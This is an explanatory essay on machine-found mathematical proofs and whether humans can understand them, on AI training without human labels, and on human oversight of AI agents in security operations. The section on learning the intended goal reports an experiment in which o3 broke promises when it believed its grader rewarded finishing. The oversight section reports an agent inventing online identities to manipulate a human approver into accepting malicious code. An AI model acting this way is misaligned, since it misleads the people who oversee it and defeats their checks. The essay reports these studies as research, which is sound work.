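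A person can therefore know exactly what the machine did and why that settles the question, and lack only a deeper reason why every item on the list works. People can also state an outline of the Riemann proof, but the part they haven't read includes the main new estimate. Nobody could say in advance, as Appel and Haken could of their proof, that a patient assistant would find only more of the same in it. This is why Gamburd places the turning point at the loss of human understanding, which may come well after machines are first used.

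### Short proofs

People have absorbed some machine results in only days. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is three lines long. Claude Fable 5 was working on the problem during the World Cup final on 19 July, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. By 21 July, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) had checked the counterexample in a second proof assistant, Isabelle, as reported in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Tao posted what he called a "digestion" of it on his blog, What's new, that same day.

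His explanation starts from school algebra. Multiply an expression with first powers, such as *z* − *w*/2, by one with second powers, and the result has third powers. Different pairs can give the same result:

*w* × (*z*² − *w*²/4) = *z*²*w* − *w*³/4

(*z* − *w*/2) × (*zw* + *w*²/2) = *z*²*w* − *w*³/4

(*z* + *w*/2) × (*zw* − *w*²/2) = *z*²*w* − *w*³/4

These three pairs, up to signs, are the three points that the counterexample maps to the same point. The map takes a pair to its product, and different pairs can have the same product, so the map is not reversible as a whole. It is still reversible near any one pair. If the two factors share no root, a small change to the product moves each root only a little, so one can still tell which factor each root belonged to.

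Such a pair has five numbers, but the three-dimensional conjecture is about maps with three numbers. Tao imposes two conditions on the five numbers, which leaves a curved three-dimensional space inside a five-dimensional one. With the right choice of condition, a polynomial change of variables turns this curved space into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can prove this in a page of algebra, but he writes that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

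Tao, one of the best mathematicians alive, can explain most of the counterexample and verify the rest. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen (2026), in *Jacobian Conjecture*, use simple properties to explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but regard the coefficients as still unexplained. Tao's algebra produces those coefficients, so whether anything is left to explain depends on whether deriving them counts as explaining them.

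In the logic puzzle 3-SAT, the solver must set many switches on or off to meet a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of switches. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. As with the Jacobian conjecture, people did not have to learn from the machine's first proof.

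On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every operator of a standard kind on an infinite-dimensional space must carry some smaller part of the space into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), by Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that the paper gives a counterexample, which Anthropic's researchers confirmed and proof checkers accepted. A specialist can read five pages in a day but may not understand them in that time, since the Jacobian counterexample was even shorter and looked like a miracle to Tao at first.

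### How AI models write proofs

Mathematicians often complain that AI proofs are hard to read. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for a measurable difference between AI and human proofs by asking AI models to re-prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model received only the statement and the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it was allowed to use.

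The researchers then compared what each proof relied on with what Euclid's own proof relies on, in Thomas Heath's English translation. Their measure of similarity was:

similarity = number of items that both proofs cite ÷ number of items that either proof cites

If Euclid cites A, B and C, and a model cites B, C, D and E, they share two of the five items, so the similarity is 0.4. The similarity averaged about 0.37 between Opus and Euclid, but about 0.68 between two Opus runs.

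The models tended to start from the basics, which Li and colleagues call "building from the ground up". About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of Euclid's. Its proofs were also longer, averaging 568 words to Euclid's 314. Telling GPT-6 Astra to rely on established propositions made almost no difference.

The set-up may explain some of the gap, since the models had to list everything they used, while Euclid uses many definitions without citing them. But it can't explain all of it, because the models also reached further back when the researchers counted only citations of earlier propositions. A more serious weakness is that the study has no human comparison group. If a modern mathematician proved the *Elements* again without looking at Euclid's text, those proofs might differ from Euclid's just as much.

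The results also don't suggest that the models reason in an alien way. About 73% of the Opus proofs followed the same logical path as Euclid's, although usually in finer or coarser detail. Where the paths differed, roughly half of the extra items Opus cited were results that Euclid's proof ultimately depends on. Nobody tested readers, so the study can't show whether building a proof from the ground up makes it harder to understand.

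Some evidence suggests that models can write acceptably about modern mathematics. Tao describes a trial called First Proof, in which mathematicians supplied ten research problems whose solutions they had never put online. Experts judged the answers of four AI systems for correctness and clarity. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed minor revisions at most.

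### Tao on digestion

Tao divides the work of solving a problem into five stages. Someone has to find a proof, verify it and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest and accept it, and work it into the standard theory that students learn. AI speeds up the first two stages far more than the last two, so he expects proofs to pile up in between. A website for problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI-generated proofs. No expert has yet vouched for a substantial number of them, and some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to do so.

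Better writing by AI would help, but Tao thinks it could also do harm. When a human author struggles with a step, the text usually shows it, perhaps through an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers learn where to slow down. An AI can remove these signs and leave a proof that is "easy to read and hard to learn from". As a student, Tao struggled through Jean Bourgain's papers, and he credits that effort with teaching him how Bourgain thought.

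He suggests that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof nobody can properly explain should count as incomplete even if software has verified it. By this standard, the Riemann proof was incomplete when Alpöge released it and remained so after the shorter code of 25 November.

### Whether the machines have new ideas

Two well-known mathematicians have proposed ways to tell whether a machine is doing more than searching. One of them, Peter Sarnak, proposes the AlphaZero Test, in which a machine has to settle the Ramanujan conjecture without any existing theory. He contrasts AlphaZero with Stockfish, a program that builds on human chess theory.

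None of the recent successes started from nothing. OpenAI's agents had the work of Córdoba and the others on fluids to build on, so Gamburd likens their proof to Stockfish. Alpöge guided Claude for months, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. These successes therefore can't confirm or refute Sarnak's prediction that a machine without theory would fail. But starting from nothing is a strict test of originality, because no human mathematician does that either.

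Timothy Gowers observed in August 2026 that the machines' successes were mostly counterexamples, which they found by drawing on wide knowledge and trying unpromising routes. He would be more impressed by proofs whose methods are "new and surprising" but seem natural in hindsight. The Riemann proof is not a counterexample, and its long chains of theta lifts may be the sort of method he means. Nobody can judge that yet, because a method can seem natural only to people who understand it, and an original method that nobody could understand would not meet his standard.

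Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing new conjectures and definitions. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible. He argues that proving theorems is not the main purpose of mathematics, and that nobody has said what loss function would lead a machine to discover algebra or calculus. This autumn's proofs answer only part of that objection, because they show that machines can settle the hardest questions people have asked, but not that machines can invent the next theory.

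### Whether a proof that nobody understands is worth having

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics. They say that some flawed attempts have turned out to be exceptionally valuable, and that mathematicians want methods and concepts as well as correctness. They cite Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought such an oracle would end mathematics, since new ideas come out of the search for proofs.

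The Riemann archive is more useful than Rav's oracle because it contains an argument that people can analyse. But even a bare answer is useful. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that a fast test for prime numbers always gives the right answer if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. That guarantee now holds whether or not anyone can explain why the hypothesis is true.

A proof that people can read may still be unreliable, as another event of 20 November showed. Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several readers had found problems in the draft with the help of AI models. People could read the draft, unlike Alpöge's code, but they could not rely on it as they could on the code.

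Gamburd worries more specifically about proofs that no one could ever read. Mathematicians have always accepted theorems they hadn't checked themselves, but he compares that trust to a promissory note, since anyone with the training could ask to see the reasons. A community that accepted an unreadable proof would be taking the theorem on authority, as medieval Christians took articles of faith. Both of the autumn's long proofs are safer by this standard, because the obstacle to reading them so far has been time.

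Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations of what a proof should provide. A checked proof gives everyone a good reason to believe the theorem, and opponents of Weatherall and Wolfson can accept that it may give little else. Klainerman gives the example of Niels Abel, who proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois later explained why, through the symmetries of the solutions. His theory transformed algebra, while mathematicians essentially forgot Abel's proof. Abel's proof was less valuable than Galois's explanation, but it still gave mathematicians a good reason to believe the result.

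The remaining dispute is about money and credit. Park fears that once machines can find and check proofs, universities and funders will decide they no longer need to pay people to understand them. He proposes funding "comprehension residencies", whose holders would explain major machine proofs. Since training rewards a valid proof whether or not anyone can follow it, somebody will probably have to pay for clarity separately.

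### In which sense machines now exceed people

Machines now perform better than people at settling open problems. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the Riemann proof as the moment they realised this. Klainerman's objection limits the claim to proving theorems, which is only part of what mathematicians do.

Tao notes that current AI tools also reveal little about how they solve problems, especially when a company keeps the model's workings secret. Readers of an AI proof usually get only the finished product, without the false starts that a human author can describe.

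The third sense, in which people can check a result without understanding why it holds, applied to the Jacobian counterexample for a few days in July. In early December it still applies to the central estimate of the Riemann proof, and it is hard to judge how long that will last. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, but he said so before Sernau's group shortened the code.

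Nothing in the record shows that machines have produced a result that no person could ever understand. People's rapid progress in understanding the Riemann proof is mild evidence that it is not such a result, but they have had only two weeks and have yet to explain the hardest step. Even decades of failure would not prove that the step is beyond human understanding, since people took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

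## Whether learning still depends on human teaching and chosen data

A proof assistant can mark a machine's proof without help from a mathematician, so a system can practise mathematics far faster than people could grade its work. Nothing comparable can mark a verdict on a suspicious file, which is why the security firms say that people must supply the answers. But human teaching consists of four separate inputs, and a machine may take over one of them while people go on supplying the rest:

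- Examples are the material a system learns from, such as files, games or pages of text.
- Labels are the answers attached to the examples, such as "malicious" or "clean".
- The goal, or scoring rule, determines which outputs count as good. For the small malware detector, it was the squared difference between total and label.
- Somebody also has to choose what to train on, which means both which examples to use and what to measure in each one.

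### Go without human games

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first learned from thousands of games between people. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a successor that skipped this stage. Its neural network started with random moves and played against itself, with a search program looking ahead from each position. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves and the eventual winner. The better network made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from. After three days, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

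*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero used no human data or guidance, and no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. But those rules are unusually informative, because they determine the goal, which moves are legal and who has won. The program could therefore generate unlimited examples and correctly label every finished game. AlphaZero, whose chess concepts grandmasters later studied, learned in the same way.

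Six months before AlphaGo Zero appeared, ESET warned on WeLiveSecurity that Go was a poor guide to fighting attackers who keep adapting, because its rules are predictable. A malware detector also can't find out whether a file is malicious by playing against itself.

### Questions that software can mark

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a language model that learned to reason by trial and error. The model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, programming or logic. A simple program gave credit for a correct final answer and for the right layout. Each answer's score then became:

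(score − average score of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 scores

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the correct ones and less likely to produce answers like the wrong ones. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

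Nobody showed R1-Zero how to solve the problems. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's.

People had still written most of the text the model first learned from. It was built on an earlier model that had learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens, mainly web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. People also collected the questions and their answers, and wrote the scoring rules.

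R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples in a more conversational style and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks. This is a small, measured example of the conflict Gamburd worries about between rewarding correct answers and getting readable ones.

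A program can't check whether a reply is helpful, so DeepSeek used one of its older models to compare pairs of replies, and kept 66,000 pairs in which one reply was clearly better. These labels also came from a machine, but they were less dependable than a program's checks. DeepSeek limited this part of the training to a few hundred steps, because a model that trains for longer against another model's judgment may find ways to exploit it. DeepSeek relied on people to write or annotate examples where it had no reliable signal. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that a model's competence limits the quality of the rewards it can give as a judge.

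### Models that set their own questions

R1-Zero still needed people to collect questions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both invent programming exercises and solve them. It could give itself a program and an input and predict the output, or work backwards from the output to an input, or write a program that matched a set of inputs and outputs. Python ran the programs to get the correct answers. For setting an exercise, the model earned:

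1 − the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeded

An exercise the solver got right in two of eight attempts would earn 0.75. Trivial or impossible exercises earned nothing, since the solver couldn't learn from them.

The average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters on programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its kind, trained on 57,000 curated problems. But the "zero" refers only to this stage of training. People supplied the pretrained model, the three types of exercise, the reward formula, Python, and one seed program that just returned its input, though Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without the seed program.

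When a model sets its own training questions, their quality can decline. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, studied R-Zero, in which one copy of a model sets mathematics questions and another answers them. R-Zero has no outside check, so it treats the most common answer as correct. Over five rounds, the share of questions that made sense fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. After ten rounds, the model scored 11.57 points below the starting model. The researchers then trained the answering copy to reject faulty questions and discouraged the question-setting copy from repeating itself. This version finished 5.75 points above the starting model, but it had first learned to recognise faulty questions from a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, whose reference answers the researchers reviewed.

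Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, looked for what keeps such a loop stable. Their model wrote short Python programs and predicted their output. In some runs it was rewarded for correct predictions, and in others only for giving the same answer across 16 attempts. Some runs used a filter that admitted a program to the training data only if it ran without error and gave the same output twice. Before this training, the model's accuracy was about 14%.

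| Reward for the solver | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 71% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Answers that agree with each other | 67% | 0.2–0.7% |

Without the filter, the model rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the full reward. Rewarding correct answers also failed, because the training data filled up with programs whose output varied from run to run, so the model had no stable answer to learn.

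The filter runs each program twice and compares the results, without using any known right answers. In this experiment, that was enough to replace a person choosing the training data. The filter works because Python gives a definite result for most programs. In a toy language where every program gives a definite result, Pu and colleagues found that models rewarded for correct answers no longer collapsed when the filter was absent, but they hardly improved.

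### What a model loses by learning from itself

The best-known argument that machines will keep needing human data is based on *model collapse*. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) use this term in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* for the degradation that occurs when each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output. The models first lose the rare features of the original data. Later generations converge on a narrow range of outputs that may bear little resemblance to that data.

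A bell curve is enough to show the effect. Take a normal distribution with a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Draw 100 samples and fit a new normal distribution to them. Then throw the samples away, draw 100 more from the new distribution, and repeat. Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so each fit multiplies the expected variance by 0.99:

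expected variance after 100 rounds = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

This assumes that the variance is the sum of squared distances divided by 100. Statisticians often divide by 99 instead, which corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance at 1. Shumailov and colleagues use the corrected formula and prove that the variance in a run still falls to zero with probability 1. A number that rises or falls by half each round, with equal probability, behaves similarly. Its average never changes, but one rise and one fall leave it at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original size.

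Model collapse may take a long time. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that the number of training rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per round. In a model that only records how often words occur, a word that appeared 1,000 times in the original text has at least a 63% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

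Shumailov's group also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. Successive generations trained only on generated text got worse, though they still learned part of the task. When the researchers mixed in 10% of the original text each time, the models got only slightly worse.

That points to the usual reply, which is that nobody has to throw the original data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that models of various sizes and types tended towards collapse when generated data replaced the real data, and avoided it when generated data accumulated alongside the real data. The bell curve behaves in the same way. If every sample stays in the pool, the pool holds 100 × *t* samples in round *t*, and the fit multiplies the expected variance by:

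1 − 1 ÷ (100 × *t*²)

The first three factors are 0.99, 0.9975 and 0.9989. They approach 1 so quickly that about 98% of the variance remains after 100 rounds, compared with 37% before.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) finds that collapse can also be avoided, again for normal distributions, when the real data in the mixture dwindles. However, *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model's progress. Both findings can be true because a model can stop improving without forgetting anything. *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions of model collapse in the research, some of them conflicting, and argues that the popular version of the threat is oversimplified.

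Keeping the old data helps, and so does checking the generated data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified selection of synthetic data worked much better than unverified data, and in some settings better than the full human-written dataset.

ESET's warning about detectors that learn from their own output describes a related problem, but the cause is wrong labels, whereas the bell curve loses variety even though every sample is correct. A detector could have both problems, becoming worse at recognising rare malware while repeating its old mistakes with more confidence. Its old labelled samples would protect it less than the original data protects the bell curve, because the curve's true shape never changes, while people keep inventing attacks that don't appear in even three decades of correctly labelled files.

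### How much labels and expert choices help in security

An MIT experiment from 2016 measured how much an analyst's labels help a machine-learning system. In *AI 2*, Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues worked with the security company PatternEx on 3.6 billion log lines, covering three months of activity on a large online platform. Their system summarised each user's daily behaviour in 24 numbers, and three methods that need no labels scored how unusual that behaviour was. An analyst then labelled a short list of cases, half chosen by those scores and half by a second model trained on the analyst's earlier labels. The system used the new labels in the next day's training.

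| Method, with 100 cases a day for 12 weeks | Attacks caught, out of 318 |
|---|---|
| Looking for unusual behaviour only | 42 |
| Adding the analyst's answers | 143 |
| Also starting with 28 days of older labels | 211 |

By the last week, with 200 cases a day, the system with feedback caught 86.8% of attacks, compared with 7.9% for the search for unusual behaviour. Labels helped this much because unusual behaviour is often innocent.

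The experiment was a simulation on recorded logs, and it treated unreported attacks as normal behaviour, so a system got no credit for finding them. It is still good evidence that labels matter, but weaker evidence that people must provide them, because Veeramachaneni and colleagues didn't try labels from another source, such as a more capable model.

In 2017, Trend Micro examined the choice of what to measure by comparing expert-chosen features with an end-to-end model. Tsao, a data scientist at the firm, reports that the researchers grouped similar files into clusters. In the easier test, every test file had a similar file in the training data, while in the harder one, the researchers kept whole clusters out of training.

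| Test | Expert features | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Similar files in training | 99.87% | 99.39% |
| Whole clusters kept out | 95.21% | 92.49% |

The first gap is between 13 errors per 10,000 files with the experts' choices and 61 without them, though Tsao calls it extremely small. On the unfamiliar files the figures are 479 and 751, so the experts' choices prevented more than a third of the mistakes. In the same year, AlphaGo Zero dropped the few hand-designed features that earlier versions had used, and became stronger. It needed human hints much less because it could generate as many correctly scored games as it needed. A firm with limited labelled malware needs such hints more, though more labelled files or a better network could narrow the gap.

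### Whether a model learns the intended goal

People wrote the scoring rule in all of these systems, but a model may not learn what they meant by it. It might instead learn to aim at whatever its *grader*, the automatic process that scores it, seems to reward. Such a model behaves identically to one that learned the intended goal as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. They did this with an early and a late version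 of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run that left out safety training.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents made a difference of 16 percentage points for the early version and 78 for the late one. In coding tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences on trivial matters such as quotation marks, while conflicts between other parties' preferences had much less effect. The trend was stronger in some tests than others, and models with safety training may behave differently.

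More of the same teaching might not fix this. A model that correctly predicts its grader's judgments also gets full marks on every additional question, so the scores can't show what its goal is.

Developers can also teach a model by explaining goals and the reasons for them in words, as Anthropic attempts to do in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. A reason can apply to a situation that no scoring rule covers, but someone still has to decide what the model should value and write down why. The o3 experiment shows that training on documents can change what a model does, but it doesn't show whether a model that has learned good reasons will follow them when it expects a grader to reward something else.

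### Which inputs people can stop supplying

The answer depends mostly on whether something other than a person can mark the work.

| Field | Examples | Labels | Goal | Choice of what to train on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | The program's own games | The rules of Go | People | The program, once people have picked the game |
| Mathematics and programming with checkable answers | Human text first, then machine-made exercises | Software | People | Increasingly the model, with a filter |
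| Writing and advice | Mostly human text | People, or models that judge less reliably | People | Mostly people |
| Detecting attacks | Files and logs | Analysts, other models or sandboxes | People | People and machines |

Machine learning no longer needs labels written by people in Go or in much of mathematics and programming. In security, other sources can replace some of the analyst's labels, but none gives the certain answers that Python or the rules of Go provide. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most language tasks also lack a reliable automatic check, and treats getting language models to improve entirely on their own as an open problem.

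Machines can do without human examples only in Go and similar games. Every language model described here started from text that people wrote, but developers can reuse that text without asking anyone to write more. A model may therefore depend heavily on human knowledge while needing very few human teachers. This is a much weaker dependence than the one the security firms describe. The goal is the only input that people supplied in every case. Writing a scoring rule takes far fewer people than labeling millions of files, so even a permanent need for human goals wouldn't keep many analysts employed.

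## Whether a person's final say works in practice

Even if a detector could learn without analysts' labels, somebody would still have to decide what to do about its alerts. Kaspersky wants an expert to have the final say. This makes an organisation safer only if the expert has time to review each case and decides better than the machine would alone.

### How an alert becomes a decision

A typical alert begins when detection software notices something suspicious, such as an office computer contacting an address that criminals have used. The software opens a ticket, and an analyst carries out *tier-1 triage*, which means closing the alert as harmless or escalating it to more experienced colleagues. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe this work from the inside, because two of them spent 14 months studying a university's SOC while working regular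 shifts there. For an alert about an outside address, an analyst goes through these steps:

1. Look up the address in services that collect reports of malicious ones.
2. Search the organisation's logs to see which internal address contacted it.
3. Match that internal address to a device.
4. Find out who uses the device.
5. Decide whether this is an intrusion, write a report, and close or escalate the ticket.

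People spend most of their time copying details from one system into the next, and a small fraction of it making the final judgement.

If the alert is real, the next step is to contain the threat, for instance by locking a stolen account or cutting a computer off from the network. A person can have one of three roles in all this:

- **In the loop:** nothing happens until the person approves it.
- **On the loop:** the software acts by itself while the person watches, with the power to stop or reverse what it does.
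- **Reviewing afterwards:** the person checks a sample of finished cases and corrects the software or its rules.

A team can mix these roles. It might let software close alerts by itself but require approval before the software disconnects a server.

### Too many alerts, too little time

Suppose, as an illustration, that a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and a person spends five minutes on each:

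10,000 × 5 minutes = 50,000 minutes ≈ 833 hours ≈ 104 eight-hour shifts

The organisation would need 104 analysts working on nothing else every day, including weekends. Some SOCs receive even more alerts, tens of thousands a day according to *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025).

Most organisations receive far fewer alerts. Kohgadai (2026) reports a median of about 100 a day in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, based on a survey by Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts. But five minutes per alert is also optimistic, because the same survey found that a thorough investigation takes a median of about 45 minutes. A hundred such investigations would take 75 hours, more than nine eight-hour shifts, and 18% of the SOCs surveyed had fewer than five full-time analysts.

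Speed is a separate problem, and hiring more people only partly solves it. Kohgadai cites the security firm CrowdStrike's figures for *breakout time*, which is how long intruders take to get from the first computer they control to another. The average was 29 minutes. The fastest was 27 seconds, which is too little time for anyone to approve a response. In Prophet's survey, the median alert waited 23 minutes before an analyst opened it. If the alert went off at the moment of the break-in, the analyst in an average attack would then have six minutes to investigate before the intruder reached another computer.

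Reviewing afterwards avoids both limits, but it is a poor way to find a particular mistake. Suppose software closes all 10,000 alerts, five of which were real attacks, and analysts check a random 200. That takes about two shifts. The chance that the sample includes even one of the five is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

A sample like this can show that the software's overall error rate has risen, but nine times out of ten the sample would miss all of that day's attacks.

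### What security teams do now

Companies that sell security software paid for most of the recent surveys, and they benefit if readers conclude that people can't keep up. In a survey by Dropzone AI, 39% of respondents used AI in full production (Kelly, 2026, *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*). Only 2% of organisations fully investigated every alert. ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring, found that people still have to resolve 68% of detected threats by hand (Woollacott, 2026, *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution*).

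The surveys differ on how many alerts nobody investigates. The table adds figures from TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), which covers a Ponemon Institute survey for the AI company Crogl, and from TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026).

| Who paid for the survey | Alerts left uninvestigated |
|---|---|
| Prophet Security | 28% |
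| Crogl | More than half |
| Dropzone AI | 55% |
| Vectra AI | 63% |

The companies asked different people and probably counted different things as an investigation, so an average of these numbers would mean little. Even the lowest is more than a quarter, so many alerts would realistically get no verdict without a machine. In Prophet's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to matter.

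Teams that use AI are still cautious about letting it act. Among the AI users Prophet surveyed, 57% had a person review every verdict before closing the alert. 13% limited their AI to reading and reporting, 44% let it recommend actions for a person to carry out, and 43% let it take low-risk or medium-risk actions automatically. Nobody gave it complete freedom. Darktrace's survey found similar caution.

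### Products that act without approval

In July 2026 Blackpoint Cyber released an AI agent that contains threats by itself when its confidence in a verdict is high. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) says the agent handles identity threats, such as an intruder using an employee's account, in Microsoft 365 and Google's equivalent.

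How well this works depends on whether the software's confidence is justified. If the software is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% certainty, one in twenty of those verdicts locks out an innocent employee. That is annoying, but someone can restore the account in minutes. The same error rate would be intolerable for software that could stop a factory's production line.

Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent makes the opposite kind of decision. It examines emails that employees have reported as suspicious and closes the reports it judges harmless before an analyst sees them. An overseer on the loop will hear about a wrongful lockout because the employee who can't log in will complain, but may never learn that the agent has dismissed a real attack.

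### The dispute over approval

In August 2026 several speakers at Black Hat, a large annual security conference, argued that a person's approval is the wrong safeguard for many AI agents. One reason, according to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), is that companies will soon be running thousands of agents. According to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026), OpenAI's Fotis Chantzis proposed giving each agent its own identity, permissions limited to its current task, and a record of everything it touches. A separate monitoring layer could then examine an agent's attempts to gain more access "without demanding manual approval for every step".

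SC Media's *Black Hat* reports that another speaker, Ben Hanson of the security firm Zenity, used the phrase "least agency" for limiting what an agent can do. Banstola's group built an AI assistant along these lines for the university's SOC. It could look things up but could not change anything, so a bad run did no damage beyond a wasted investigation, and nobody needed to approve its steps.

Critics of human approval also doubt that reviewers stay alert. Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security says people soon stop paying attention, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. The training organisation SANS describes a person who clicks "approved" on 50 decisions a minute, or one every 1.2 seconds, as decoration.

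An agent might try to manipulate the person who approves its work. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent invented online identities and used them in a failed attempt to get a person to approve malicious code.

Vuksan (2026) takes the opposing view in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, arguing that a fast verdict is of little use without good evidence. His example is the 3CX breach of 2023, in which attackers hid malicious code in a genuine, signed update to 3CX's telephone software. The small malware detector from the first section subtracts 1.2 from a file's score for a known publisher's signature, so the signature would have made it more likely to pass the update. Vuksan proposes four tests for AI agents to pass before anyone lets them close alerts. He co-founded ReversingLabs, which sells tools for examining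 software files, so he has a stake in demanding more evidence.

However, the breach doesn't show that people would have done better. Some customers took their security software's warning about the update for a false alarm. The breach is a good reason to check what a file does instead of trusting its source, whoever makes the final decision.

### Whether a reviewer improves a machine's decisions

The main psychological worry is *automation bias*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine didn't flag. In a randomised experiment cited in the report, 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations and corrected its mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort. *When Helpfulness Overrides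 Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research from aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to do. This is a risk for analysts in a busy security operations centre (SOC), who nearly always have a lot to do.

These results may exaggerate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for automation bias came from online workers with no stake in their tasks. Studies of experts doing something like their real jobs found a weak effect or none. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from West Point, the US military academy, with the general public in an experiment on identification tasks. After adjusting for differences such as age and trust in AI, the West Point participants had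 about 60% lower odds of following wrong advice on an easy question.

A reviewer can also do harm by overruling a machine that was right, so the best test is whether the two together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. A negative *g* means the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone.

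| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

The combinations beat people working alone by 0.64. The gain on creative tasks came from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was probably too large to be.

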